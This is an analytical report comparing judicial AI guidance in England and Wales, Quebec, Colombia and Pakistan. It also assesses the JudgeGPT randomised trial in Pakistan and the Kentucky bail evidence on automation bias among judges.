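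The objection to using AI for legal analysis is that current public chatbots "do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning". That was a reasonable view of many chatbots in 2025, but it gets weaker with each new model. Elsewhere, the guidance warns that AI text can seem highly persuasive and still contain obvious substantive errors, which is a more lasting reason for caution.

Judges must check the accuracy of anything an AI tool gives them before they rely on it. They must also "always read the underlying documents", so a judge with a summary of a 500-page file still has to read the 500 pages. The summary can help to organise the material but cannot replace the reading.

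Under the guidance, judges should treat anything they type into a public chatbot as published. They should use work devices, refuse an app's requests for access to other data, and report accidental disclosures. They should also turn off a public chatbot's history where they can, because the provider then deletes the conversations after 30 days. Deletion protects the parties' privacy, but it destroys the best evidence of what the judge asked and when. An appeal court would want that evidence if it had to establish whether a judge like Padilla had decided before consulting ChatGPT.

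Judges in England and Wales generally don't have to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment, and the guidance makes no exception for AI. The highest court in Chubut reasoned similarly. A judge may still choose to disclose AI use, as a tax tribunal judge did in *VP Evans v HMRC* in 2025. But with voluntary disclosure, the parties learn about AI use from the judges most open about it, who are probably also among the more careful.

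### Birss and the finished judgment

Lord Justice Birss, the lead judge for AI in England and Wales, uses AI to check his judgments after he has written them. In Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says* (2026), he describes uploading the finished text to the judiciary's secure chatbot, probably Copilot Chat, and asking it to look for inconsistencies. Its answers are sometimes wrong, he finds, but often show a way to make the text clearer. He says clerks can do the same job, but the software takes seconds. He knew of no judge who used AI to write entire judgments.

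This use is about as safe as AI help with a judgment can be. Birss has already worked through the reasons, so the software cannot anchor him to an outcome he has not considered, and he can judge each suggestion against a text he knows well. This use also matches what human assistants are allowed to do in the United Kingdom.

Software that is given only the judgment can detect that the heating fails on 1 November on page two and on 11 November on page six, but not that the judgment omits the plumber, because nothing in the text refers to him. A judge who takes a clean result as confirmation that the judgment is right would be showing automation bias, since the software has checked only whether the text is consistent with itself.

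### From guidance to approved tools

On 9 October 2026, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary added a *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. It covers how the courts adopt and supervise AI tools, while the 2025 guidance continues to advise individual judges. The statement bars AI from deciding outcomes or replacing judges' reasoning, assessment of evidence or exercise of discretion, according to Scottish Legal News' *England: Judiciary sets out safeguards for use of AI*. A steering group under the lead AI judge must assess the legal, ethical, security and other risks of a new product or use before it goes ahead.

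The word "displacing" is open to interpretation. A judge who asks a system for an outcome has clearly let it displace judicial reasoning, but one who decides first, gives three reasons in a sentence and has the system expand them into four pages might say that it has only written them out. The echo that Liu and Li describe in Shenzhen could arise in the second case.

The statement also requires judges to review, verify and approve every AI output they use, and to use only approved tools. *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026) lists the conditions for approving a tool, which include keeping data in the UK and disabling web access. This goes further than the 2025 guidance, much of which explains how to use public chatbots safely. Disabling web access makes leaks less likely and stops the software from bringing in material the parties have never seen. But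 the software then can't check whether a case exists unless the court connects it to a legal database.

Before issuing the statement, the courts ran pilots on summaries, transcripts, chronologies, redaction, plain-language writing and document analysis. The pilots tested how reliable the tools were and how much human checking they needed. Error rates for each task would be useful to judges in other countries too. For example, judges would check a chronology differently if they knew that one in twenty contained a wrong date than if they had only read that AI makes mistakes.

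The next AI trial may be harder to reconcile with the guidance. The Ministry of Justice plans to give Crown Court judges, who hear serious criminal cases, AI assistants that analyse case material and do legal research, according to Scottish Legal News' *England: Judges to test AI assistants in bid to speed up Crown Court cases*. The guidance does not recommend using AI for legal research. A specialised tool with a good legal database could justify an exception, but the judiciary would then need to say which tools the warning still covers.

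A government ministry running a trial of judges' tools also raises a question about judicial independence. Judge Opperman of the Johannesburg High Court in South Africa addressed this question in a concurring judgment in *FJL v TGO*. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Judicial decision-making* (2026) reports her view that the judiciary should keep control over how AI systems for courts are developed, bought and used. The government is often a party in court, so it should not alone choose the software that summarises the evidence against it. England's steering group partly meets this concern because a judge chairs it.

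### Quebec: almost nothing that touches a decision

The Tribunaux judiciaires du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* cover the province's Court of Appeal, Superior Court, Court of Québec and municipal courts. They advise judges not to use generative AI to reason about the law, analyse facts, weigh evidence or credibility, decide who wins, or draft any part of the analysis or outcome. They also advise against using AI to find outside information that could influence the decision if the parties have had no chance to respond to it. The English guidance does not discuss this risk.

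Judges may consider AI for a few secondary tasks:

- administrative work unrelated to judicial reasoning
- correcting, rephrasing or translating text that the judge has already written
- arranging facts that the judge has already identified into a chronology
- summarising testimony or a document in strictly descriptive terms
- finding information in a specific document that the judge supplies.

CFJC Today reported that judges in Quebec may use AI to edit and translate, but the official text excludes draft judgments from this permission. Under a separate rule, judges should not give an AI tool their drafts or their notes on a current case. A judge could use a chatbot to polish a speech, but not a ruling. Birss's favourite use of AI would therefore go against the advice in Quebec, even though he writes every word himself first.

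The main reason for Quebec's ban on uploading drafts is probably confidentiality. England's judges have a private chatbot, but Quebec's have no approved, secure tool, so uploading a draft could reveal the result to a technology company before the parties hear it. The guidelines are open to revision if Quebec's courts get secure tools, and this ban would be an obvious candidate. The ban on using AI to draft reasons has a different basis, which a more secure tool would not change. In Tribunaux judiciaires du Québec's *Utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026), the four heads of the courts say that generative AI cannot do the judging "même en partie" (even in part).

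The rule on summaries is the hardest to apply. AI may restate what someone said and in what order, but only the judge may select what is relevant, decisive or credible. Dmitry Shniger, a Toronto lawyer interviewed in Canadian Lawyer's *Quebec's judicial AI guidelines tell judges only what not to do* (2026), calls this distinction unworkable. He also thinks it wastes AI's main strength, pointing out inconsistencies.

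Shniger is right that the line is unclear, because any summary has to leave something out. Suppose the tenant testifies for twenty minutes and mentions once that the plumber came at ten at night. A summary that says "the tenant turned a plumber away in December" contains no opinion or false statement, but leaving out the hour could decide the case. The guidelines require the judge to check generated text against the notes, recording or transcript. The judge can easily catch a false sentence this way, but can catch an omission only by going through the whole testimony again. According to the guidelines, checking can cancel out the time saved.

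Shniger also objects that the guidelines leave judges very little material to work with. Judges may not enter confidential information, and the courts acknowledge in an annex that very little information about a pending decision falls outside the protected categories. Judges also may not pass on the parties' documents without first checking them for hidden instructions, and the guidelines do not explain how to do this. When in doubt, they should abstain. Shniger agrees with the substance of the prohibitions but wanted the courts to explain good uses as well as bad ones. The guidelines state that they do not encourage judges to adopt AI, so the courts may have intended this.

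The annex also contains an eight-step checklist for judges considering a use of AI, which is the most useful idea in the document. The steps include checking whether judges formed their own analysis before consulting the tool, avoided using its output as a starting point for the reasons, and kept a record of their earlier work. A dated record of such work could have settled most of the doubt about Padilla's ruling. The checklist is optional and has no legal force.

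### What Quebec's judges did with AI

The Superior Court had tested AI before the guidelines came out. Its *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (Superior Court of Québec, 2026) gave 22 volunteer judges access to nine specialised assistants between December 2025 and March 2026. The court started the project partly because several judges were already using AI without supervision. The assistants could revise and translate text, search particular laws and check citations, but the court did not authorise their use for drafting judgments or interpreting the law.

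The judges opened 893 sessions in 98 days, over half of them with the writing assistant. The team also tested the nine assistants with 90 questions it had written itself. Average scores ranged from 7.8 to 9.8 out of 10, with writing and translation scoring highest and legal research lower. The only answer with made-up content came from the assistant meant to verify citations. If each assistant got ten questions, that was one in ten of its answers. Ten questions are too few for a reliable error rate, but the result is enough to show that judges should check citations in a legal database instead.

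No judge reported that AI had influenced a decision, and 84% said they had kept their professional autonomy. This is weak evidence that AI had no influence, because people affected by anchoring usually don't notice it. Nineteen volunteers answered the final survey, and volunteers probably like AI more than their colleagues do. The court's leadership also couldn't see the judges' conversations with the assistants, which protects judges' independence but prevents the court from checking their answers against what they did.

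Midway through the project, a Microsoft update changed how the assistants behaved, and the team had to test everything again before continuing. A tool may therefore behave differently a few months after a court approves it. Approval needs a date and a version number, and someone has to repeat the tests after each change.

### Rules elsewhere

The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix C*, from an Australian review of AI in courts, compares guidance from many countries. Almost all of it leaves the final decision to the judge. The rules on disclosure and records vary much more. New Zealand does not require judges to disclose AI use. Under South Korean guidelines, written by a research society within the courts, judges should give enough information about their use of AI when it significantly affects a defendant's rights in a criminal case. The High Court of Kerala, in India, bans AI for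 decisions and legal reasoning, and tells courts to record every use of an AI tool and how a human verified the result.

Kerala's rule is the most useful for oversight because it requires courts to record both the use of AI and the check on its output. A court that kept such records could count how often judges found errors. If a thousand entries all read "verified, no changes", the court would also have reason to doubt that anyone was checking.

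In the United States, the federal courts have only interim suggestions, and states write their own rules. California requires any court that does not ban generative AI to adopt a policy on its use by staff, and by judges for work other than deciding cases. A separate, similar standard covers judges' use of AI in deciding cases. South Carolina prohibits its courts from using AI to draft orders and opinions "without direct human oversight and approval", which implies that courts may use AI for drafting if a human oversees and approves the work.

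Guidance on AI can easily overlook court staff. Canadian Lawyer's *How Canada's courts are regulating, using, and evaluating generative AI* reports that only three Canadian courts said they had rules for law clerks' use of generative AI. Quebec's joint guidelines are addressed only to judges, although a judge who never uses a chatbot could still receive a chatbot-written memo from staff.

### The rules compared

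Colombia's guidelines, which bind its judges, make a useful comparison with the two sets of advice.

| | England and Wales | Quebec | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting of reasons | Not listed as a task; AI may not displace judicial reasoning | Advised against, apart from purely descriptive passages | AI may help, but may not assess evidence or solve legal problems |
| Approved tools | Approved tools only, with data kept in the UK and no web access | None available yet | No free general chatbots |
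| Verification | Judge reads the documents and approves every output | Judge checks all generated text against the source | Judge checks that results are true, relevant and sufficient |
| Disclosure to parties | Generally not required | Not required | Required if AI affects a substantive decision |
| Records | None required by the guidance | Optional note of the judge's earlier analysis | Tool, date, purpose and instructions, in the judgment or case file |
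| Enforcement | No penalties in the guidance | Recommendations only | Binding, but without penalties of its own |

Quebec sets the strictest limits on judges' use of AI, but a party there would find it harder than one in Colombia to discover that a judge had ignored them. In Colombia, a litigant can at least look for the required record and complain if it is missing. In Quebec and England, the first sign of a problem would probably be an invented case or a line of chatbot text left in the judgment.

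### Is writing the reasons part of deciding?

Quebec's ban on AI drafting rests on the view that justifying the result is part of judging. As in the rent dispute, a judge who has to answer the losing party's argument in writing may find the answer weak and change the outcome. On this view, a judge who decides first and then delegates the reasons also delegates part of the decision.

The Quebec Superior Court gave guidance on AI drafting that extends to judgments when it set aside the arbitrator's award in April 2026, according to BLG's *The Superior Court of Québec sets aside an arbitral award* (2026). *Don't use artificial intelligence in reasons for decision* (Blake, 2026) reports that the court cited the risk of invented references and also found AI's rigid, programmed logic incompatible with discretion. The second objection is weaker because it fits older software with fixed rules better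 than language models, which can give different answers to the same question. Their inconsistency may be a bigger problem for discretion than rigidity.

The case for letting AI draft judgments starts from judges' workloads. Karin Schwartz, a California trial judge, has about 930 civil cases and a third of one research attorney's time, while a federal judge may have roughly 350 cases and several clerks. In *Beyond chatbots*, Schwartz (2026) expects the gap to grow, because AI makes it cheaper for lawyers and litigants to file more and longer documents. She says courts should openly consider AI drafting, though not that they should adopt it, and that the tools should be tested for the task and confined to the case record and the relevant law. Some California courts have already begun using AI to help with drafting. In *Keep humans on the bench*, Kralik (2026), a retired Los Angeles judge, recalls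 his alarm at reading that a pilot programme there was helping judges write rulings.

Supporters of delegating drafting to AI can also point out that clerks draft judgments in much of Europe and the United States, and most people accept these as the judge's own once the judge has signed them. If writing were essential to deciding, many existing judgments would be defective. Opponents can reply that some legal systems object to clerks drafting too. Judges in the United Kingdom are consistent on this point, since they hold that neither AI nor assistants should write the judgment. Where clerks draft, they can also disagree with the judge, which an AI system told to justify a result will rarely do.

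The backlog is the stronger argument. Opponents can answer that courts should hire more judges and research attorneys, which Schwartz also wants, and that careful checking uses up much of the time saved. But governments may not pay for the extra staff, and a party who waits two years for a carefully written judgment is also harmed. Without an AI draft, an overloaded judge might write two paragraphs by hand that barely mention the losing side's argument, rather than ten thoughtful pages. Supporters can add that the evidence for the value of writing comes mostly from judges describing their own work.

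Longer reasons help the losing party only if they are the judge's real ones. Suppose the judge rejected a tenant's defence because the tenant seemed evasive, but the system's draft attributes the result to a clause in the lease. The tenant would then appeal against a reading of the clause that played no part in the decision. Two paragraphs giving the judge's real reasons would help her more.

The value of writing out the reasons also depends on the case. Doing so is unlikely to change the judge's mind if a borrower admits the debt and the only question is the interest. Writing them out matters far more when witnesses contradict each other or the law leaves the judge a choice. The guidance in England and Quebec sorts AI uses by task, so it treats reasons the same way in both kinds of case.

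As a compromise, the judge could write the answer to the losing party's best argument before seeing any draft, because that part is the most likely to change the outcome. The system could then write the history of the case, the undisputed facts and the calculation of interest. In the rent dispute, the judge would write one paragraph on why turning away a plumber at ten at night counts as obstructing the repair. That might take a quarter of an hour, and a judge who could not finish the paragraph would have reason to reconsider. The judge would still have to read the file personally, to know it well enough to recognise the tenant's best argument.

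## Pakistan: a randomised trial of an AI assistant for trial judges

The arguments over AI drafting in England and Quebec rest mostly on judges' views of their own work. In Pakistan, researchers built an AI assistant for trial judges called JudgeGPT, decided at random which judges would receive it and with what training, and tracked how they used it. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports that districts with more trained judges closed more cases and had no more appeals per case. The trial is good evidence of how judges use such software, but weaker evidence that it speeds up courts. It did not measure how often judges accepted the software's mistakes.

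Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union. At the end of 2024, its trial courts held 82% of the country's 2.26 million pending cases. The judges in the randomised trial each decided about 115 cases a month and had little help with research or drafting.

The researchers developed JudgeGPT with the Federal Judicial Academy, which trains Pakistan's judges. One of the researchers, Elliott Ash, taught the courses. They declare no financial interest, but they were evaluating their own tool.

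### How JudgeGPT answers a question

JudgeGPT is a chatbot that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models and retrieves passages from 128,292 judgments dated 1900 to 2024 and 943 statutes. The developers cut each document into overlapping passages of roughly 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words). When a judge asks a question, the system chooses search terms, ranks the passages by how well their words match those terms, and gives the top ten to the model. The judge can open these passages from footnotes in the answer.

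The footnotes help a judge notice when the model has misread a source, but not when the search has missed one. If a judge asks whether a tenant may withhold rent while the heating is off, the search will favour passages that contain those words, so an important judgment about a "lessee" and "uninhabitable premises" might rank eleventh. The model would never receive it, and the judge could open all ten footnotes without learning that it exists.

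The model has hidden instructions to cite only cases that the system has given it. These should reduce invented citations, but a model can fail to follow instructions. The researchers do not report how often JudgeGPT invented or misstated a source.

### Three groups and three starting dates

The trial covered 118 districts and 1,559 judges, about half of the country's trial judges. The researchers divided the judges into three groups.

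| Arm | Judges | JudgeGPT | Course | Start of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | How to use JudgeGPT in court work | March 2024 (487), September 2024 (492), February 2025 (218) |
| Generic training | 180 | Yes | Technology and law in general | February 2025 |
| Control | 182 | No | Technology and law in general | February 2025 |

The targeted course consisted of six 90-minute evening lectures over three weeks. Judges practised research, summarising and drafting with JudgeGPT, and learned to check its answers against the sources. The control group took the generic course, which covered subjects such as legal search tools and bias in AI. This let the researchers separate the effects of JudgeGPT and its training from those of attending lectures and earning a certificate.

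By the end of 2024, 979 judges had received targeted training, and nobody in the other two arms had started. According to the AEA RCT Registry, where economists register their trials, these 979 were the first volunteers, and in February 2024 the researchers randomly divided them into 487 who got access immediately and 492 who had to wait until September. Both groups ended up in the targeted arm, so apparently only the 580 judges who started in February 2025 could have been placed in any of the three arms.

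The main analyses compare all 1,197 targeted judges with the 182 controls. Most of the 1,197 had volunteered in the first round, and early volunteers may be keener on AI. The arms were similar in age, experience and initial support for AI, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

### Training and use

Judges with targeted training sent about 212 more prompts than the control group, which had no access to JudgeGPT. Judges with generic training, who had access but weren't shown how to use the tool, sent only about 25 more. Some of this difference is probably because most of the targeted judges had the tool for longer and their course set assignments that required AI. But 40 weeks after getting access, targeted judges had still sent more than 200 prompts each, compared with fewer than 50 in the generic group.

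Use declined more than these averages suggest. Judges sent 35,473 prompts in September 2024, when the second group was in training, but only 3,232 in May 2026. By then, 234 of the 1,531 registered accounts were active. Some judges may have moved to newer commercial chatbots, where the project's logs would not record their prompts.

The researchers surveyed the judges about three months after the courses, and roughly 1,070 answered. In the control group, 55% said they used generative AI in their work at least once or twice a week. The trial therefore compares JudgeGPT with the chatbots judges were already using, not with work done without AI. Targeted training raised the share of frequent users by 13 percentage points.

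That increase was about 21 points for the first group of judges, who were trained a year before the others. For the judges who started at the same time as the control group, it was about 8 points, which is too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of this size. The later judges may have had less to gain because chatbots were more familiar by 2025, or the first volunteers may have been more enthusiastic from the start.

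Support for using AI in judicial work rose by about 0.2 points on a four-point scale in both arms with access. Access alone was apparently enough to make judges like the tool more, but training increased their use of it.

### From 20% of judges to 1,848 cases

The researchers could compare individual judges on use and attitudes, but not on closed cases, because Pakistan publishes only yearly totals for each district. Instead, they calculated each district's exposure, the number of judges assigned to targeted training in March 2024 as a share of the judges working there in 2023. They then tested whether the number of closed cases in 2024, compared with the three previous years, rose more in districts with higher exposure.

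The researchers estimate that raising exposure from zero to 100% would add 9,239 closed cases a year in a district. Median exposure was about 20%, which gives 0.20 × 9,239 ≈ 1,848 extra cases. That is a 6.3% increase for the average district, which closed about 29,200 cases a year. Many districts are far smaller, however, and for one that closes the median of 11,731 cases a year, the increase would be 16%.

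The effect per trained judge is much larger than 6.3%. An average district has about 20 judges, so 20% exposure means four trained judges, each responsible for 462 extra cases a year. A judge normally decides 115 cases a month, or 1,380 a year, so each trained judge would have had to become about a third more productive.

The estimate of 462 extra cases is hard to reconcile with how little the judges used the tool. A judge who works 2,000 hours a year has about 87 minutes per case, so 462 extra cases represent some 670 hours of work. Trained judges sent a little over 200 prompts in their first 40 weeks, or about five a week, so each prompt would have had to save around three hours. Using the tool to draft a long judgment might save that much time, but using it to correct grammar would not. The most likely explanation is that the true effect is smaller than the estimate, though the course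 may have improved judges' work in other ways, or trained judges may have passed on what they learned to colleagues.

### Why the case figures are weaker evidence

The trial randomised which volunteers received training first, but not how many judges volunteered in each district. Well-run courts might have more volunteers and also clear their backlogs faster, with or without JudgeGPT. The researchers could reduce this problem by comparing districts with the same share of volunteers but, by chance, different shares trained first. Their published estimates adjust for the number of judges and vacancies, but not for the number of volunteers.

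The number of closed cases also changes greatly from year to year. It fell from 3.7 million in 2021 to 1.8 million in 2022, then rose to 3.3 million in 2023 and nearly 5 million in 2024. The 2024 rise was 50%, about eight times the estimated effect of JudgeGPT. The researchers adjust for changes that affect all districts equally. But if the cause of the 2024 rise increased closures more in districts with many volunteers, the estimated effect of the training would include some of that rise.

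The 492 judges who started in September 2024 make the comparison even less clear, because they count as untrained in the exposure figure although they had JudgeGPT for the last months of the year. The paper's summary statistics also list, without explanation, a maximum of 48 for the share of trained judges, although a share cannot exceed 1. This may be a mistake in the table, but if the calculation used the same values, the 6.3% figure could be wrong.

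Several checks support the researchers' result. The estimate stays positive when they leave out any one region, and it is far larger than most of the estimates they get from randomly reshuffling the exposure figures 1,000 times. Districts with high and low exposure also followed similar trends before 2024. These checks make coincidence unlikely, but they don't rule out that more ambitious courts had more volunteers. The trial's original plan also didn't list case closures as an outcome, which gave the researchers more room to make choices after seeing the data.

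Even with these problems, the trial's design is better than Shenzhen's before-and-after comparison because it compares districts over the same years. But it cannot separate the effects of the software and the training. The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* concludes that most of the gains disappear without training. This is a fair description of the usage figures, but the case data end before anyone in the generic arm received JudgeGPT.

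The first 979 volunteers offered a much better comparison because they were assigned to groups at random. From March to September 2024, 487 of them had JudgeGPT and 492 were waiting for it. If court registries can still count the cases each of these judges closed in those six months, researchers could estimate the effect directly.

Mehmood and colleagues also calculate that each dollar spent on running JudgeGPT saves the courts about $38.50. They assume eight judges with the tool can do the work of ten without it, so the figure depends on the same one-third gain in productivity. The estimate leaves out the labour costs of building and maintaining the system, and no court reduced its number of judges. Since JudgeGPT costs only about $78 a year per active user, it could still be worth the money if the true gain were much smaller.

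### Appeals and the quality of opinions

Parties did not appeal more often in districts with more trained judges. Appeals averaged 19.4 per 1,000 closed cases, and the estimated effect in a district with 20% exposure is a fall of about 0.17, or less than 1%. This is too small and uncertain to count as an improvement, but it suggests that the extra cases did not lead to a large increase in appeals.

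The figure covers appeals within the district courts, where a different judge hears them. Parties may have appealed some 2024 decisions in 2025, after the data end. Data on reversals by higher courts would be more useful because they would show how often those courts found a decision wrong, but the researchers expect these data to take several years to become available.

The researchers studied about 4,000 opinions that judges submitted as part of the courses. They had no complete archive to sample from because Pakistan does not systematically digitise trial court judgments. A judge who can choose which opinions to submit will probably send good ones, and is unlikely to send one written in a hurry from an unchecked AI draft.

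Detection software classified about 15% of the text in the control group's opinions as AI-generated. Many control judges were evidently drafting with other chatbots, which fits their survey answers. The share classified as AI-generated was 8.5 percentage points higher among judges who used JudgeGPT after targeted training. It was 28 points higher after generic training, but that estimate is very imprecise.

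The researchers then used a newer model, GPT-5-mini, to compare the clarity, presentation of the facts and legal reasoning of opinions each judge wrote before and after the training. It rated the later opinion higher in about 59% of comparisons for judges who had JudgeGPT and targeted training, and in 42% for the control group.

To test this method, two Pakistani lawyers each rated the same 90 pairs of opinions without knowing who had written each opinion or which came first. Leaving out ties, the lawyers agreed with each other on the better opinion 73% of the time, and the model agreed with them almost as often, 70.6% of the time. When both lawyers preferred the same opinion, the model also preferred it 75.9% of the time. Guessing would produce about 50% agreement, so the model's ratings are informative.

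The evidence of better quality is still weak. It comes from 259 judges, and the difference is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The measure also can't detect some of the most serious errors, because the lawyers and the model compared two opinions with each other and did not check either against the case file. An opinion in the rent dispute that left out the plumber could win the comparison because its account was simpler.

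Opinions were about as long and as readable as before, and another model-based test found no clear change in bias related to gender or religion. The estimated number of references to statutes and precedents fell by about three from an average of seven, although the uncertainty is so large that the true change could be zero. The researchers treat this result as reassuring, but it doesn't establish that legal argument held steady.

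### What judges asked for

JudgeGPT's usage logs are among the trial's most valuable results because courts rarely publish what judges ask a chatbot. A language model sorted the conversations by the judge's apparent purpose. Nearly 60% of prompts asked for information, such as the time limit for an application. In about a fifth, the judge had already decided on the content and asked the software to write, edit or format it. In roughly another fifth, the judge delegated substantive work, giving little guidance and asking for a decision, the reasons or a whole opinion.

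The middle group includes both decide-first drafting and simple grammar correction, while the last group includes draft-first drafting. One judge described a dispute between two brothers over a business that one said had belonged to their late father, then asked, "what should be the fate of case?" Another asked whether to grant bail to a man accused of smuggling. On average, a judge asked for the right ruling in a specific case in about 8% of their conversations. These judges knew that the system stored their prompts, so judges with private chatbot accounts might ask such questions more often.

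Targeted training made judges more likely to use JudgeGPT to improve and summarise text, and less likely to ask it open legal questions, as the course had recommended. A judge can check a summary against the original document, but an open question may produce a plausible rule with no obvious source to check. Trained judges were also more likely to make the decision themselves and then ask the software to carry it out. This protects the judge's control of the outcome but risks the echo that Liu and Li describe.

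Targeted training changed the mix of uses, but it also greatly increased the total number of prompts. If a fifth of prompts handed over substantive work in both arms, a judge with targeted training would have sent about 42 of them and a judge with generic training about five. Even if targeted training halved that share, the judge who received it would still have sent 21. A court that promotes a drafting system therefore has to monitor the number of such requests as well as their share of all use.

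### The errors nobody counted

The trial did not directly measure automation bias, which would have required knowing which of the AI's answers were wrong and whether the judges noticed. The researchers could have tested this, for example by giving judges a draft with a false date or an invented precedent and counting how many corrected it, but they did not. The bail decisions in Kentucky offer better evidence on whether judges follow a machine's recommendations.

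The classification of the logs can't fill this gap, because the model that sorted the conversations read the judges' prompts but not JudgeGPT's answers. In Telkom University's *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026), Mehmood explains that it was not feasible to have legal experts evaluate large numbers of judgments. Even a small sample would help. Lawyers could check the citations in 300 stored answers, then look for the false ones in opinions that the same judges submitted. This would give a rough error rate for the software and some idea of how many errors the judges missed.

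The participants were also volunteers, who may be more careful with AI, or more trusting of it, than colleagues who have to use it. The Decoder points out that JudgeGPT ran on an older type of model and expects newer ones to produce larger gains. Newer models would probably help judges more with each task, but judges may also check a tool's output less when it is usually right, so errors in signed judgments may not fall as much as the software's error rate.

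### The Supreme Court's conditions

In a rent case, *Ishfaq Ahmed v Mushtaq Ahmed*, the Supreme Court of Pakistan set conditions for using JudgeGPT and similar tools. Mehmood and colleagues date the ruling to 2024, but CW Pakistan's *Supreme Court Urges Cautious Use of AI in Pakistan’s Judicial System* (2025) reports that the court heard the case in March 2025 and issued its detailed judgment that April. A man in Lahore had rented a house to his brother, who stopped paying rent in July 2016. The eviction case had lasted more than seven years, and the court took the delay as an occasion to discuss how AI could make judges more efficient.

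The High Court of Sindh's *Fortnightly Bench Update* (2025) summarises the conditions. AI may help with legal research, case management and drafting, but human judges must make the decisions and remain responsible for them. A human must review AI output for accuracy, bias and errors before it enters the decision-making process. AI must not compromise the constitutional right to a fair trial. In the same ruling, the court praised the Federal Judicial Academy for introducing JudgeGPT and warned of invented references, hidden reasoning and automation bias.

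According to Nukta's *Use of AI in courts*, the ruling cites a study in which GPT-4 gave false legal answers 58% of the time, and requires judges to "trust-but-verify". That rate is out of date for current models, and JudgeGPT's retrieval should have made it more reliable than GPT-4 alone. But judges need to know how much checking the tool requires, and the trial provides no error rate. Even with a duty to verify, judges may not check enough.

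The court ruled on the subject again later in 2025, in *Abdul Salam Khan v Bank Al-Habib Ltd*. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI integration in Pakistan’s criminal justice system* (2026) reports that this ruling described efficient case management with AI tools as a constitutional responsibility. The two rulings are compatible, since courts can use AI to schedule hearings without using it in decisions. But a judge with several hundred pending cases may feel more pressure from the duty to be efficient than from the duty to check.

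The first ruling had also recommended national guidelines, and the National Judicial (Policy Making) Committee issued them on 29 April 2026. The News' *Here are key guidelines for AI use in Pakistan courts* (2026) reports that the guidelines keep judges as the final decision-makers, require safeguards against bias and protect litigants' data. Each high court can adapt them to its own needs. They permit "predictive analytics", which could mean forecasting a court's caseload or who will win a case. Forecasting who will win is harder to reconcile with the rule that AI must not replace a judge's decision.

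The guidelines also call for structured training of judges and court staff. The trial supports this, since training changed how much judges used JudgeGPT and what they used it for. The Federal Judicial Academy could also measure automation bias in its courses by having judges correct AI drafts that contain known errors. If most judges caught an invented precedent but didn't notice that a draft left out a piece of evidence, the next course could spend less time on citations and more on comparing drafts with the case file.

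## Bail recommendations and automation bias among judges

Some of the clearest evidence of how real judges respond to a machine's advice comes from bail decisions in Kentucky, where software sorted defendants by risk but drafted no text. In June 2011, a new law attached a recommendation to only some risk levels. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, estimates that the recommendation alone made judges 30 to 40% more likely to release defendants near the cut-off without requiring money. Other researchers find that risk tools barely change what judges do. These findings can both be right, but neither shows how many errors judges miss in a judgment drafted by AI, which apparently nobody has tested on sitting judges.

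### Bail by telephone

In Kentucky, judges usually make the first bail decision in a phone call lasting a few minutes. A pretrial officer calls the judge within 24 hours of the defendant's arrival at the jail and describes the defendant and the alleged offence. The judge then decides whether the defendant must post money to be released. Albright calls a decision not to require money "lenient bail".

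The officer also works out a risk level from twelve yes-or-no questions. A new charge while another case is pending adds seven points, for example, and a prior felony conviction adds one. Totals of 0 to 5 count as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. Judges heard only the level, so a single point could move a defendant from moderate to high.

The law took effect on 8 June 2011, after the state's jail and prison population had grown for years. It recommended lenient bail for defendants at low or moderate risk but did not change how risk was calculated.

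| Risk level | What judges could hear before the law | What they heard afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Low or moderate | The level | The level and a recommendation of lenient bail |
| High | The level | The level |

A judge could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk". About 90% of cases fell into the low and moderate groups, but judges had granted lenient bail in only 32% of all cases. The state would have had to set the cut-off at 4 points instead of 14 to match the judges' existing habits.

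### Separating the recommendation from the score

Albright used high-risk cases as a comparison group, because a simple before-and-after comparison could mislead if something else might have made judges more lenient that summer. The dataset covered about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. The rate of lenient bail hardly changed for high-risk defendants, but for the others it rose by about 15 percentage points from 31%, an increase of roughly half.

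Albright then looked at cases close to the cut-off between moderate and high risk. After the law, defendants just below the cut-off were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail than those just above it. Besides the different recommendation, judges heard "moderate" instead of "high" for the defendants below the cut-off, and fewer of these defendants had felony convictions. Both of these differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that gap leaves 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation. Judges granted lenient bail in 16% of cases with a risk score of 14, so this is an increase of about 40%.

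The law also required officers and judges to discuss the risk level, which had been optional. Some of the 6.2 points could therefore come from judges hearing the level for the first time. To estimate how often this happened, Albright compared defendants on either side of the cut-off between low and moderate risk, who got the same recommendation. The gap between them was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it, which suggests that judges had already used the level in about 80% of cases (7.9 ÷ 9.9). Allowing for the other 20% puts the effect of the recommendation between 4.6 and 6.2 points, or 30 to 40%. McKay's *Who decides?* (2025), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, gives 50% for cases near the cut-off, but it relies on an earlier draft.

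As another check, Albright looked at people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Judges can see without a checklist that these people are low risk, but the rate of lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

These estimates are less precise than they look, because they rest on less than three months of cases from before the law. The range of 30 to 40% also doesn't include uncertainty from chance. Still, the jump is obvious in the raw monthly figures and absent among high-risk defendants, so the law almost certainly caused it.

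### Belief and cover

Most Kentucky judges already had the defendant's risk level, and the recommendation followed automatically from it, so it gave them no new information about the defendant. If they had cared only about predicting who would miss court or commit a crime, the recommendation should have had little effect.

Albright's preferred explanation is that a recommendation shields the judge from some of the blame. If a released defendant commits a crime, everyone can see the judge's mistake, but if the judge jails a harmless defendant, nobody can prove that release would have been safe. When the recommendation is to release, the judge can share the blame for a visible mistake with whoever made the recommendation. Albright told McKay that some of that blame may go to the legislature.

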